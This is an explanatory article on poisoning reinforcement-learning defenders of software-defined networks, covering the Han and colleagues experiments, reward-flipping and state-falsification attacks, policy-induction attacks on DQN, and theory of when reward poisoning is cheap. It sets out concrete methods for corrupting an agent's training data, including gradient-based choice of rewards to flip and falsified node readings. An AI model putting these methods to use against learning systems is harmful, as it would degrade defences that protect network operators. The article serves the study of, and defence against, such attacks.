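# Poisoning and protecting reinforcement-learning defenders of software-defined networks

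## What does it mean to poison a network defender that learns?

A software-defined network (SDN) is a computer network whose switches take their instructions from a central, programmable controller. Because one program can reconfigure the whole network through that controller, researchers have used SDNs to test automated defence. The defender is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It watches for compromised machines and isolates them, patches them or moves an important service out of the attacker's reach. An attacker can poison this learning by corrupting the rewards, or the defender's observations of the network, so that the defender learns to defend badly.

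### The network and its controller

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a software-defined network (SDN) as three layers. The application layer, at the top, holds the programs that deliver services. These programs pass their network requirements to the controller, which translates them into low-level instructions. The infrastructure layer, at the bottom, consists of the switches that forward the data. Conventional networks are slow to reconfigure because every switch has its own control unit, so an SDN moves control from the switches into software.

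Software-defined networking (SDN) suits an automated defender. Because the controller has a view of the whole network, the defender can read the status of every machine and link in one place. Through the same programming interface, it can cut a machine off, reconnect it or migrate a server. This centralization also concentrates the risk, since a false reading in the controller's view can affect any decision the defender bases on it. The attacks don't depend on SDN itself. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by largely the same group, describes SDN as a platform chosen for demonstration.

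### What the defender learns from one experience

Suppose a toy network has five machines: two laptops that the attacker already controls, a file server to which both laptops connect, a critical server behind the file server, and a workstation attached to the critical server. The defender has to keep the attacker out of the critical server while keeping as many of the other machines as possible clean and connected. Its state *s* is a row of bits, the encoding Han and colleagues also use, with one bit for each machine (1 for compromised, 0 for clean) and one for each link (1 for on, 0 for off). The machine bits are 1 1 0 0 0, in the order laptop 1, laptop 2, file server, critical server, workstation, and all four link bits are 1.

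The defender now takes an action *a*, isolating and patching laptop 1. Suppose the attacker compromises no other machines in the meantime. The network moves to a new state *s'*, in which the machines' values are 0 1 0 0 0 and the link to laptop 1 is off. The defender also receives a reward *r*, say +0.5, which depends on such things as whether the critical server has been compromised and how many machines can still reach it. The record (*s*, *a*, *s'*, *r*) is one experience, and the algorithm learns only from such experiences.

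The defender's aim is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau-t} r_\tau$$

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the defender's estimate of the return it will get by taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the family of algorithms behind one of the two defenders in the 2018 experiments, improves the estimate by moving it towards a target, which takes its name from the Bellman equation:

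$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

In the toy network, the best next move is to isolate laptop 2. If that move has a Q-value of 2.0, the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.3. If the defender estimates the value of its first move at 2.2, the gap between target and estimate (the temporal-difference error) is 0.1, and the algorithm raises the estimate slightly. Most of the target, 1.8 out of 2.3, comes from the defender's own estimate of the next state's value. An error in the estimate for one state therefore spreads to the states that lead to it.

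Nine bits allow only 512 states, few enough for a table. The 32-machine network in the 2018 experiments needed 80 bits, so a neural network has to estimate the Q-values instead. A deep Q-network (DQN) does this and stabilizes its training in two ways. It computes targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that it updates only at intervals. It also stores experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, because consecutive experiences are too similar to make good training data.

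DQN has a known bias. The maximum in the target tends to pick out whichever action the network happens to overrate. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work out a simple case: if *m* actions are all equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum overshoots by (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average. The defender on the 32-machine network chose among 68 actions, which in that idealised case would mean an overshoot of 0.97, nearly the largest error possible. Their remedy, Double DQN (DDQN), lets the main network, with parameters θ, choose the next action and the target network, with parameters θ⁻, value it. Training minimises the loss

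$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta); \theta^-\big) - Q(s, a; \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The remedy is partial because the target network is an older copy of the main one, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out.

The replay buffer matters for poisoning because it makes the defender train on the same record more than once. In the original DQN, according to Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, each experience came up eight times on average. Their own method, which the DDQN defender uses, draws some experiences more often than others:

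$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the size of the experience's temporal-difference error plus a small constant, and α sets how strongly the error counts, with α = 0 giving every experience the same chance. New experiences enter at the highest priority so that the learner sees each at least once. The method aims to spend training time on surprising experiences, and it is still in use. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to language models. But a false record can also be surprising, and Schaul and colleagues warn that the error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

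The other defender in the 2018 experiments uses Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), which was introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016). A3C learns a policy π(*a*|*s*), the probability of each action in a state, together with an estimate of how good the state is. It makes an action more likely when the results are better than that estimate. Several copies of the agent explore in parallel threads, and their variety stabilises training, so A3C does not need the replay buffer that DQN uses for this purpose.

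### Why learning in service lets the enemy teach

Han and colleagues assume that the defender keeps gathering data and updating its model while in use, rather than training once in a laboratory and then staying fixed. This can help it adapt as networks and attackers change, but it also means that part of its training data comes from a network in which the attacker is already active.

Security researchers recognized this problem well before deep reinforcement learning. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observed that the adaptability that makes machine learning useful for security is also a vulnerability. One of their examples is a spam filter that its owner retrains on incoming mail. Before a campaign, a spammer sends harmless messages containing the same words as the planned spam in a different order. If the owner retrains the filter on these messages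 before the campaign starts, the filter learns that those words are innocent and lets the spam through.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a slower version of the trick, called "boiling frog" poisoning, used against a detector of abnormal network traffic. The attacker adds a little useless traffic along one route and increases it every week, so that each time the detector is retrained, it accepts slightly more as normal. With weekly growth of 5 or 15 per cent, the detector missed significantly more of the later denial-of-service attacks within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks to have this effect but was harder to notice. Benjamin Rubinstein, who worked on this research, later co-wrote the 2018 paper on SDN defence.

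Poisoning a reinforcement-learning defender can also affect what it learns later, because its actions change the network it learns from. If poisoning makes the defender isolate the wrong machine, its next experiences come from a network in which that machine is offline and the attacker is still spreading. A spam filter is less exposed to this problem, since its verdict on one message has little influence on which message arrives next.

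Freezing the model would prevent attackers from poisoning it through further learning. But they could still deceive the defender when it makes a decision, and it could no longer adapt, which was the reason for using a learning defender.

### Kinds of attack

Researchers still use Barreno and colleagues' vocabulary. A causative attack influences the learner through its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained model already makes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the more familiar terms poisoning and evasion. It notes that data poisoning applies to every style of machine learning, including reinforcement learning.

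An attack is targeted if it aims at a particular case and indiscriminate if it aims at a broad class of them. These definitions come from classifiers such as spam filters, so Han and colleagues had to adapt them to an agent that takes actions. In their indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to keep the defender from taking whichever action it currently rates best. In their targeted attack, the attacker tries to keep the defender from taking the specific action that a fully trained defender would take at that point, which also requires knowing what good defence looks like on this network.

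In the attacks on network defenders, the attacker plants false positives (clean machines reported as compromised) and false negatives (compromised machines reported as clean) in the defender's input. For a spam filter, the same terms describe mistakes in the output.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the defender's model and can calculate which corruption will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and typically trains a surrogate model, works out the corruption on it, and relies on the same corruption working against the real defender. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), notes that even so, attacks through a surrogate usually assume partial knowledge of the training data or the model. White-box results are most useful as a worst case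 for judging a defence.

### From a video game to a network

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, applied training-time attacks to deep Q-networks (DQNs). They targeted a DQN that was learning to play Pong from screen pixels. The attacker could alter the pixels slightly but could not change the score, the network's parameters or its training procedure.

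Before the attack, the attacker trained a second DQN on the negative of the game score, which produced a policy for losing, and set up a replica of the victim that would learn from the same observations. At each step of the victim's training, the attacker looked up the losing policy's move, calculated a small change to the next screen that made the replica rate this move highest, and showed the victim the altered screen. The victim's rewards soon fell below those of a learner that was not attacked, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

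The method works only if changes that fool the replica also fool the victim. In a separate test, more than 70 per cent of the alterations computed on one network also worked on another. The setup made this more likely, because the second network had a similar architecture and had trained on the same stored experiences. The attacker also knew the victim's reward function and could intervene at every step. The experiment therefore showed that an attacker can steer a DQN by altering only its observations, in one game and under favourable conditions. It did not test how much access a real intruder would need.

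Han and colleagues applied the idea to network defence a year later. Each machine in their model is either compromised or clean, so their attacker cannot make the tiny changes that are possible with pixels. It flips whole bits instead, and searches for the machines whose false status does the most damage. They also let the attacker tamper with rewards, which the Pong experiment did not allow. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by whether they disturb the state, the action, the reward or the model itself. The SDN experiments cover attacks on the reward and the state.

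The toy network shows both entry points. The original experience had a reward of +0.5 and gave a target of 2.3, close to the defender's estimate of 2.2. If the attacker flips the sign of the reward, the target becomes −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3. Training then lowers the defender's estimate of the value of isolating an infected laptop, even though that was the right move. The error has also grown from 0.1 to 0.9. Under prioritised replay with α = 0.6, a stored record with nine times the error is about 3.7 times as likely to be drawn again. That value of α worked best for this variant in the Atari tests of Schaul and colleagues. Their algorithm scales down the updates from records it draws too often, but it applies that correction in full only at the end of training.

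Now suppose the attacker leaves the reward alone and falsifies *s'*. The true state is 0 1 0 0 0, because the attacker still controls laptop 2. The attacker hides laptop 2 (a false negative) and reports the workstation as compromised (a false positive), so the defender sees 0 0 0 0 1. Han and colleagues write the corrupted experience as (*s*, *a*, *s'* + δ, *r'*), where δ is the false readings and *r'* is the reward that goes with them. If the best action in this false state has a Q-value of 0.8 and the reward stays at 0.5, the target drops to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22. This distorts the estimate about as much as flipping the reward did.

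The defender also acts on the false readings, so it isolates the healthy workstation and leaves laptop 2 with its path through the file server to the critical server. This makes the attack hard to classify as either causative or exploratory, because the same pair of false readings corrupts what the defender learns and misleads its immediate decision. A flipped reward can do harm only later, through what the defender learns from it.

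## How does the defender protect the network when nobody tampers with its training?

Han and colleagues first trained both of their defenders, the DDQN agent and the A3C agent, on a network where nobody interfered with the learning. This gave them a baseline for measuring how much a flipped reward or a false reading worsens the defenders' performance.

### A network of 32 nodes

Han and colleagues built a network of 32 nodes and 48 links in Mininet, a program that emulates hosts, switches and links. OpenDaylight, an open-source SDN controller, connected the defender to the network.

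The nodes fall into four numbered groups: 1.1 to 1.6, 2.1 to 2.8, 3.1 to 3.9 and 4.1 to 4.9. The attacker starts with three compromised nodes, 1.5, 2.7 and 3.6. The critical server is at node 3.8, and the defender can move it to node 3.9 or node 4.5. The attacker therefore starts with a node in the server's own group but none in the fourth group, where node 4.5 is.

The 80-bit state allows about 10²⁴ combinations. At each step the defender takes one of 68 actions: isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any node and its links, choose one of three locations for the critical server, or wait. The three locations presumably include the server's present one, since Han and colleagues list a move to the current location among the invalid actions. The defender can isolate or reconnect only one node per step, so the order of its moves matters. While the defender deals with one foothold, the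 attacker can advance from the other two.

### What the experiment takes for granted

Han and colleagues simplify the problem by giving each link and machine only two possible states, so their model cannot represent a slow link or a machine under suspicion. They also assume that the attacker and the defender both know the complete topology.

The defender also has a detection system that finds 90 per cent of compromised nodes and never raises a false alarm, so its view of the network is incomplete even when nobody tampers with its training. If the misses are independent, all three of the initial footholds show up in only about 73 per cent of readings (0.9³). In the follow-up study, the group reported no obvious difference at any detection rate of 75 per cent or more. The absence of false alarms may matter more for poisoning, because a defender that has seen only true reports of compromise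 in training has had no chance to learn that a report might be wrong.

The last assumption is that the attacker must compromise every node on its path to the critical server. It also infects a node only if the node is closer to the backbone (the ring of nodes that joins the parts of the network), is in the backbone, or is in the part of the network that holds the critical server. The attacker therefore moves from its foothold to the backbone, along it, and then into the critical server's part of the network. It doesn't wait, feint or change its route to exploit the defender's behavior.

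### A game with one player learning

Han and colleagues describe the contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender's utility is its discounted return, and the attacker's utility is the same number with the sign reversed:

$$U^D = R_t, \qquad U^A = -U^D$$

Under this definition, the attacker gains whenever the defender loses points, including for making a needless migration or cutting off a healthy machine. An attacker who corrupts the defender's training can therefore do well without reaching the critical server.

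A full solution to such a game would be an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender a minimum expected result against any attacker. Equilibria are hard to compute for large networks, so Han and colleagues instead looked for the defender's best response to one attacker that follows a fixed rule. The defender can treat this attacker as part of the environment, which makes the game an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. But a best response to one attacker does not guarantee a minimum expected result against others. The group planned to replace the fixed rule with a second learning agent in later work.

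### How the defender earns its reward

The reward depends on whether the critical server is compromised, how many nodes can reach it, how many nodes are compromised, the cost of any migration, and whether the action was valid. For example, isolating a node that is already isolated is invalid.

The following rule has the same ingredients but is invented for illustration, and it is simpler than the formula Han and colleagues use. For the toy network of five machines, let

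$$r = \frac{n_{\text{reach}} - n_{\text{comp}}}{4} - c$$

Here *n*<sub>reach</sub> is the number of other machines that can reach the critical server, *n*<sub>comp</sub> is the number of compromised machines, and *c* is 0.2 if the defender has just moved the server and 0 otherwise. Losing the critical server or attempting an invalid action gives a reward of −1. This keeps the reward between −1 and 1, the range to which DQN clips it.

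At the start, all four other machines can reach the critical server, and two of them, the laptops, are compromised. The defender isolates and patches laptop 1. Three machines can now reach the server and one is compromised, so the reward is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, as in the earlier example. If the defender had isolated the healthy workstation instead, three machines would still be connected but two would be compromised, and the reward would be 0.25.

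If the attacker happens to stand still, waiting gives (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, the same immediate reward as isolating laptop 1, because cutting off an infected laptop loses one connection and removes one infection. But a defender that isolates both laptops and then reconnects them, patched, ends up with four connected machines and no infections, which is worth 1.0 per step, while a defender that keeps waiting will soon lose the file server, and then the critical server behind it. The Q-value of each present move has to account for these later outcomes.

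The weights also determine how the defender trades security against connectivity. If the penalty for each compromised machine were doubled, isolating laptop 1 would give 0.25 and waiting would give 0, so the defender would have an immediate reason to isolate it. If connections were weighted heavily, the defender would tolerate more infection to keep machines online. No weighting is correct for every network, and the results that Han and colleagues report are for the weighting they chose.

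### What the two defenders learned

Han and colleagues trained each agent until well after its reward per episode had settled. The DDQN agent learned to isolate node 3.6, then 1.3, 2.2 and 2.1. This preserved 21 of the 32 nodes, meaning they stayed uncompromised and could still reach the critical server. The A3C agent learned to isolate 1.5, 3.3, 2.2 and 2.1, which preserved 20. Neither sequence includes moving the server or reconnecting a node.

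Each agent isolated only one of the three nodes that the attacker held at the start. The other nodes they isolated were initially clean, and both agents chose 2.1 and 2.2. They probably isolated clean nodes because the attacker cannot hop over an isolated node. Isolating a junction blocks every route through it, so the defender can leave the attacker in control of a node such as 2.7 and still cut the attacker's route. However, clean machines behind the junction also lose access to the critical server. Of the 11 nodes that the DDQN agent failed to preserve, it had isolated four itself, and the other seven were either compromised or cut off.

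Han and colleagues call both outcomes optimal, but one agent preserved one more node than the other, so they can't both be optimal by that count. However, the agents were maximising a discounted sum of rewards rather than the final number of preserved nodes, and the two measures may rank outcomes differently.

Han and colleagues' experiment shows that both algorithms can find a sensible defence on this network, which is enough to make it a usable baseline for studying poisoning, but it doesn't show that the problem needed a learning agent. Because the map is known and the attacker follows one rule, a conventional program could search for the smallest set of nodes whose removal separates the attacker from the server. Han and colleagues did not compare their agents with such a program.

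In *ATMoS* (2020), Akbari, Tahoun and colleagues noted that Han and colleagues had not explained how the defender obtains the status of each node, which might not be easy in a real network. They also complained that the 2018 paper failed to show the agents converging and protecting the servers. This second complaint is only partly fair, because the paper reports the final policies and the number of nodes they preserve. However, it gives no learning curve for the untampered case, so readers can't see how long the agents took or how much the results varied. The first complaint is harder to answer, because the 80-bit state depends on the output of a detection system, and the experiment represents that system's quality with a single assumed number.

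### A larger network with a less informed attacker

The follow-up study, which also circulated as *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), used a larger network of 100 nodes and 172 links. As before, it ran on Mininet and OpenDaylight, and the attacker started with a few compromised nodes and had to compromise every node on its path. The state grew to 272 bits. The defender had 200 actions for isolating and reconnecting nodes, plus those for choosing where to put the critical server.

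The main change is that the attacker, unlike the defender, now knows only part of the network map and can compromise a neighbouring node only through a link it knows. The best defence therefore depends on which links the attacker has discovered. Han and colleagues tested two cases on the same 100-node network, and the best sequences of nodes to isolate had only node 53 in common. In the first case, isolating nodes 10, 53, 81 and 80 preserved 92 nodes. In the second, isolating nodes 90, 53, 62, 22 and 31 preserved 82.

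Comparing these shares with the 21 out of 32 of the first experiment means little, even though they look much better, because the networks have different shapes and footholds, and an attacker with a partial map leaves the defender fewer routes to close. The larger network does provide a second baseline. With more than three times as many nodes, both the DDQN and the A3C agent could still learn the best defence without tampering.

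### Other learning defenders for SDN

Han and colleagues' defender decides which machines to sacrifice. Other researchers have given the learning agent different tasks, which use different data that an attacker might corrupt.

Intrusion alarms are often wrong, so cutting off every suspected machine would do too much harm. Akbari and colleagues therefore designed an agent that moves machines between virtual networks with lighter or heavier security. For *K* machines it has 2*K* + 1 actions: move any one machine up a level, move any one down a level, or do nothing. Its state consists of recent alerts from Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system. The state doesn't show which machines are compromised, so the agent has to learn what the alerts mean.

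The ATMoS design bases the reward on reports from simulated users and attackers, placed in the network during training, about how well they are doing. The experiments instead based it on how many machines were in the correct virtual network, which requires knowing in advance where each machine belongs. With one benign and one malicious machine, the agent needed 150 iterations to learn to contain a simple flood of connection requests. A stealthier attacker, which behaved normally until it found a vulnerable target, took 1,400 iterations, and adding a second benign machine raised this to 1,800. ATMoS used more realistic observations than Han and colleagues did, but on a far smaller network.

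A defender can also act on individual traffic flows. *Reinforcement Learning for Attack Mitigation in SDN-enabled Networks* (Zolotukhin, Kumar and Hämäläinen, 2020) describes an agent that sends each flow to a security appliance, drops it or lets it pass. The reward rises with the number of legitimate packets that get through and falls with the number of malicious ones. The researchers scaled the two terms so that doing nothing would score zero and any positive score would be better than having no defender. The agent trained on four copies of a small virtual network in parallel, against attacks that included guessing passwords and stealing files through disguised domain-name queries.

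More recent systems concentrate on denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker overwhelms a service with traffic. *QoSentry* (2025) uses DDQN, the same algorithm as one of Han and colleagues' defenders, to choose countermeasures that keep the network usable for legitimate users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Scalable and QoS-Preserving DDoS Mitigation* (Khozam, 2026) also uses DDQN and addresses a limitation of the 80-bit design. That design's neural network has one input for each node and link, so it fits only one computer network and has to be rebuilt if someone adds a machine. Khozam groups parts of the state together and uses neural networks whose treatment of a machine doesn't depend on its place in the input list, so the defender can handle networks of different sizes, and attacks from different entry points, without retraining.

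The defender's actions take time and use up capacity, which the reward in the 2018 experiment leaves out. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026) build their design around this problem in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*. An agent on each switch can allow traffic, raise an alert, copy the traffic for inspection, limit its rate, drop it or quarantine it. To drop or quarantine traffic, the controller must install new rules. If the switches send more requests than the controller can process, a backlog builds up and delays later countermeasures. The reward therefore counts controller load, delay and operating cost as well as security. A separate layer of language models periodically proposes changes to the safety limits and reward weights, and automatic checks test each proposal before it takes effect. In the group's tests, the full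 system cut the peak backlog by 42.7 per cent.

The systems also differ in where the agent learns. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), a platform for developing such defenders, trains the agent in a fast simulation. Hammar argues that learning directly on a working network is impractical because the agent would have to try thousands of actions, some of which would disrupt important services. Researchers then test the learned strategy in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the target network with real software and SDN switches, and put it into service only if it passes. An attack or a reconfiguration can take minutes in the twin but milliseconds in the simulation. Jamshidi and colleagues train their agents online in an emulated network, where rewards and traffic measurements arrive as the agents act. But their threat model covers only an attacker who sends traffic, and explicitly excludes tampering with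 the measurements and poisoning the training.

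## What happens when the attacker flips the signs of rewards?

Flipping rewards is the simpler of the two attacks that Han and colleagues tried on their defenders. The attacker turns a reward of +0.6 into −0.6, or the reverse, and leaves the rest of the experience unchanged. In the 2018 experiments, this slowed the DDQN defender's learning but did not stop it from finding the best actions. Other researchers have since crippled or redirected deep reinforcement learners by tampering only with rewards. The effect depends largely on which rewards the attacker changes.

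### How the attack chooses a reward

Each time the defender draws a batch of experiences from its replay buffer, the attacker calculates how a small change in each reward would affect the loss (the gradient ∂*L*/∂*r*). It excludes experiences whose reward and gradient have the same sign, then flips the sign of the reward with the largest gradient among the rest. Han and colleagues allowed between one and five flips per training iteration and capped the total at 5 per cent of all the experiences the defender gathered. The attack is white-box because the gradient depends on the defender's current Q-values.

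The effect of a flip is easy to work out for a single experience. Let *d* be the temporal-difference error, the target minus the estimate. The loss is *d*² and its gradient with respect to the reward is 2*d*, so the largest gradient simply means the largest error, and the sign test asks whether *r* and *d* have opposite signs. Flipping the reward lowers the target by 2*r*, which changes the loss by

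$$(d - 2r)^2 - d^2 = 4r^2 - 4rd = 4r(r - d)$$

If *r* and *d* have opposite signs, both 4*r*² and −4*rd* are positive, so the loss must rise. If the signs agree, flipping lowers the loss only if the error is larger than the reward. When the error is smaller, the loss still rises, as the second row below shows. Han and colleagues also remark that flipping lowers the loss when the signs agree, but they omit this condition on the size of the error.

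| Reward *r* | Error *d* | Loss before | Loss after | Passes the sign test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 1.69 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.00 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | No |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 4.00 | Yes |

The remark is wrong because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a flip is a large change. The gradient accounts for the −4*rd* term but leaves out the 4*r*² term, which is larger whenever the reward is larger than the error. As a result, the attack skips many flips that would raise the loss. In the toy network, for example, the reward was 0.5 and the error 0.1, so the flip would raise the loss from 0.01 to 0.81, but the attack skips it because the experience fails the sign test.

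The attack also does a poor job of ranking the experiences that pass. Between the last two rows of the table, it would flip the reward of 0.1 because that experience has the larger error, which would raise the loss by 0.24. Flipping the reward of 0.9 would raise it by 3.96. An attacker with the same access could rank experiences by *r*(*r* − *d*) instead, with no extra effort. So even by its own objective, the attack that Han and colleagues tested was weaker than its budget allowed.

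### Slower learning, same defence

Flipping the signs of rewards raised the DDQN defender's cumulative loss, but the defender still learned the optimal actions, only later. Han and colleagues say the delay can be significant but don't give its length. In their follow-up study, they compared four attacks on the same 32-node network and again found that flipping signs had almost no effect on the final actions.

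A higher loss is weak evidence of harm, because the flipped rewards raise it directly. Suppose an action always earns 0.6 and the attacker flips 5 per cent of its rewards at random. Even with the best possible estimate, the defender can't predict which rewards will be flipped, so the flips add about 0.07 to its average squared error. The loss can therefore stay high while the defender ranks its actions correctly.

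The delay deserves more attention than it got, because this defender is meant to learn in service and may lose the critical server before it has learned how to protect it. A defender that trains in a laboratory can train for longer.

Han and colleagues don't explain why the defender recovered. Part of the answer may be that flips spread evenly over the data do little to the ranking of actions. If the attacker flips each reward with probability *p*, regardless of the state or action, the average reward becomes

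$$(1 - p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1 - 2p)\,r$$

If each reward's sign is flipped with probability *p* = 0.05, every average reward shrinks to 0.9 of its true value. Every Q-value shrinks by the same factor, so the best action in each state doesn't change. The learner needs more data to average out the noise, which would look like a delay in learning. The ranking of actions reverses only when *p* exceeds one half.

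This explanation is incomplete because the attacker chose which rewards to flip, and that choice can change how the actions rank. Suppose the best action in some state earns 0.6 on average, the runner-up earns 0.5, and both lead to the same next state. If the attacker flips a share *q* of the best action's rewards and none of the runner-up's, the best action appears worse once 0.6(1 − 2*q*) falls below 0.5, or when *q* exceeds one twelfth. If the best action's records in that state make up a tenth of all experiences, the attacker can do this by flipping less than 1 per cent of the total, well within the 5 per cent that Han and colleagues allowed.

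The sign test may have kept the attack from concentrating its flips in this way. When the attacker flips a positive reward, training lowers the defender's estimate for that action. The next unaltered record of the same action then tends to have a target above the estimate, so its error is positive, like its reward, and it fails the sign test. The attack then flips rewards in other experiences, while training on unaltered records raises the estimate again. This is a guess, since Han and colleagues do not report which actions had their rewards flipped, but it is consistent with an attack that raises the loss everywhere without changing the policy.

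### How much a small change can do

Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, review the theory of reward poisoning for an audience in network security. One theorem, which two of them had proved earlier, limits how far tampering can move what Q-learning eventually learns. In terms of rewards, it reads

$$\lVert \tilde{Q} - Q \rVert \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \tilde{r} - r \rVert$$

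where the tildes mark the values under attack and the bars can be read as the largest change in any state and action. At γ = 0.9, no Q-value can move by more than ten times the largest change in the rewards. To make the defender prefer the worse of two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.2, the attacker must change some average reward by at least 0.01.

An attacker can easily meet this condition. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, randomly flipping the signs of 5 per cent of them changes average rewards by up to 0.1. Under the theorem, Q-values could then move by as much as 1.0, so the attacker's small budget does not explain why the DDQN defender withstood the attack. Huang and Zhu also showed that an attacker can change the learned policy in many states by tampering with the rewards in only a few, because errors spread from state to state.

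An attacker who can edit a stored set of experiences can also calculate the smallest changes that will teach a chosen policy. Huang and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues wrote this as a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve reliably. In their example, slight changes to the reward at each time step steered a simulated vehicle to a place the attacker chose. The calculation becomes impractical for very large data sets, so Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that decides on each change during training.

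### When is reward poisoning cheap?

Most of this research gives conditions under which an attack works. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) also prove when an attack can't work with little tampering. They study linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In the linear version, each state-action pair has a list of numerical features φ(*s*, *a*), and the reward is a sum of these features with weights θ, written φ(*s*, *a*)·θ. The probabilities of the next states are linear in the same features.

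The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy π†, and pays for every change to a reward in proportion to its size. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment attackable if the attacker can make any "no-regret" learner (one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to nothing) follow the target in almost every episode, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. To test for this, they search for false reward weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible advantage:

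$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{\theta^\dagger}\ \min_{s,\;a \neq \pi^\dagger(s)} \left[\,Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) - Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s, a)\,\right]$$

The minimum covers only the states the target policy visits. The false weights must leave the rewards of the target's own actions unchanged and stay within a fixed size. The environment is attackable if and only if ε* is greater than zero.

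When ε* is positive, the attacker falsifies the reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. The learner finds that departures are unrewarding and makes fewer of them, so the attacker needs to falsify rewards less and less often. When ε* is zero or negative, this decline never happens, and success would require a budget that grows in proportion to training time, even against a standard, unprotected learner.

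An environment's features can prevent this attack. Suppose a single state has two actions and one feature, which is 1 for action A and 0.5 for action B. With θ = 1, A earns 1 and B earns 0.5. The attacker wants the learner to choose B without changing B's reward. But B's reward stays at 0.5 only if θ† = 1, and then A still earns 1, so ε* is −0.5. Because both rewards depend on the same weight, the attacker can't lower A's without lowering B's. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could lower A's reward without changing B's.

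Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also design an attack for an attacker who doesn't know the environment and has to estimate it during the attack. Under several further assumptions about the data and the learner, the attack cost grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, where *T* is the number of episodes. With sixteen times as many episodes, the attack cost would be about eight times as high.

The researchers tested the prediction on three standard control tasks: a running robot, a car that must climb a hill, and a pendulum. Since none of these is linear, an algorithm first learned an approximate linear description of each. The learner adopted the target policy in 97 to 100 per cent of cases where the calculation predicted that an attack would work, and the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of cases where it predicted resistance. However, the same task could be classed as vulnerable under one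 learned description and robust under another, and the researchers offer no guarantee for the original task, so a defender's owner can't yet use the test to certify a network as safe.

For the SDN defender, the theorem is suggestive at best. The 32-node network has a finite number of states, so in principle it fits the framework as an enormous table in which every state-action pair has its own feature. In such a table the attacker has the freedom it lacks in the one-feature example, within limits on the size of each change. But the defender misses some compromised nodes and learns with a neural network, and DDQN has not been proven to be a no-regret learner. The theorem does suggest that the 2018 budget was generous. Five per cent of all experiences grows in proportion to training time, which is more than an attacker needs in the long run if the environment is attackable.

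### Attacks that defeat deep learners

An attacker can also succeed without knowing the agent's learning algorithm or how its environment works. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) limits how many training steps such a black-box attacker can corrupt and how much it can change any one reward. Within these limits, the attacker tries to make the best policy the agent learns as bad as possible.

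The attacker invents a second, false reward function and feeds the agent rewards from it. A competent learner will find a nearly optimal policy for whatever stable rewards it receives, so it learns the wrong task well. An efficient learner also limits how much the attacker needs to corrupt, because it soon spends most of its time on the actions that the false rewards favour. The attacks corrupted only a small fraction of training steps, yet in most cases they significantly reduced the performance of agents trained with DQN and other leading algorithms on classical control problems and simulated robots.

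Han and colleagues' attack flips whichever reward is convenient in the current batch, with no such false task behind it, so the flips need not agree across batches. Xu and colleagues also examined an attack they call reward flipping, which another group had used to test a supposedly robust learner, and found it inefficient. They warn that testing against weak attacks can create a false sense of security. The warning also applies to the 2018 result, because a defender that recovers from one poorly aimed attack may not recover from a better one.

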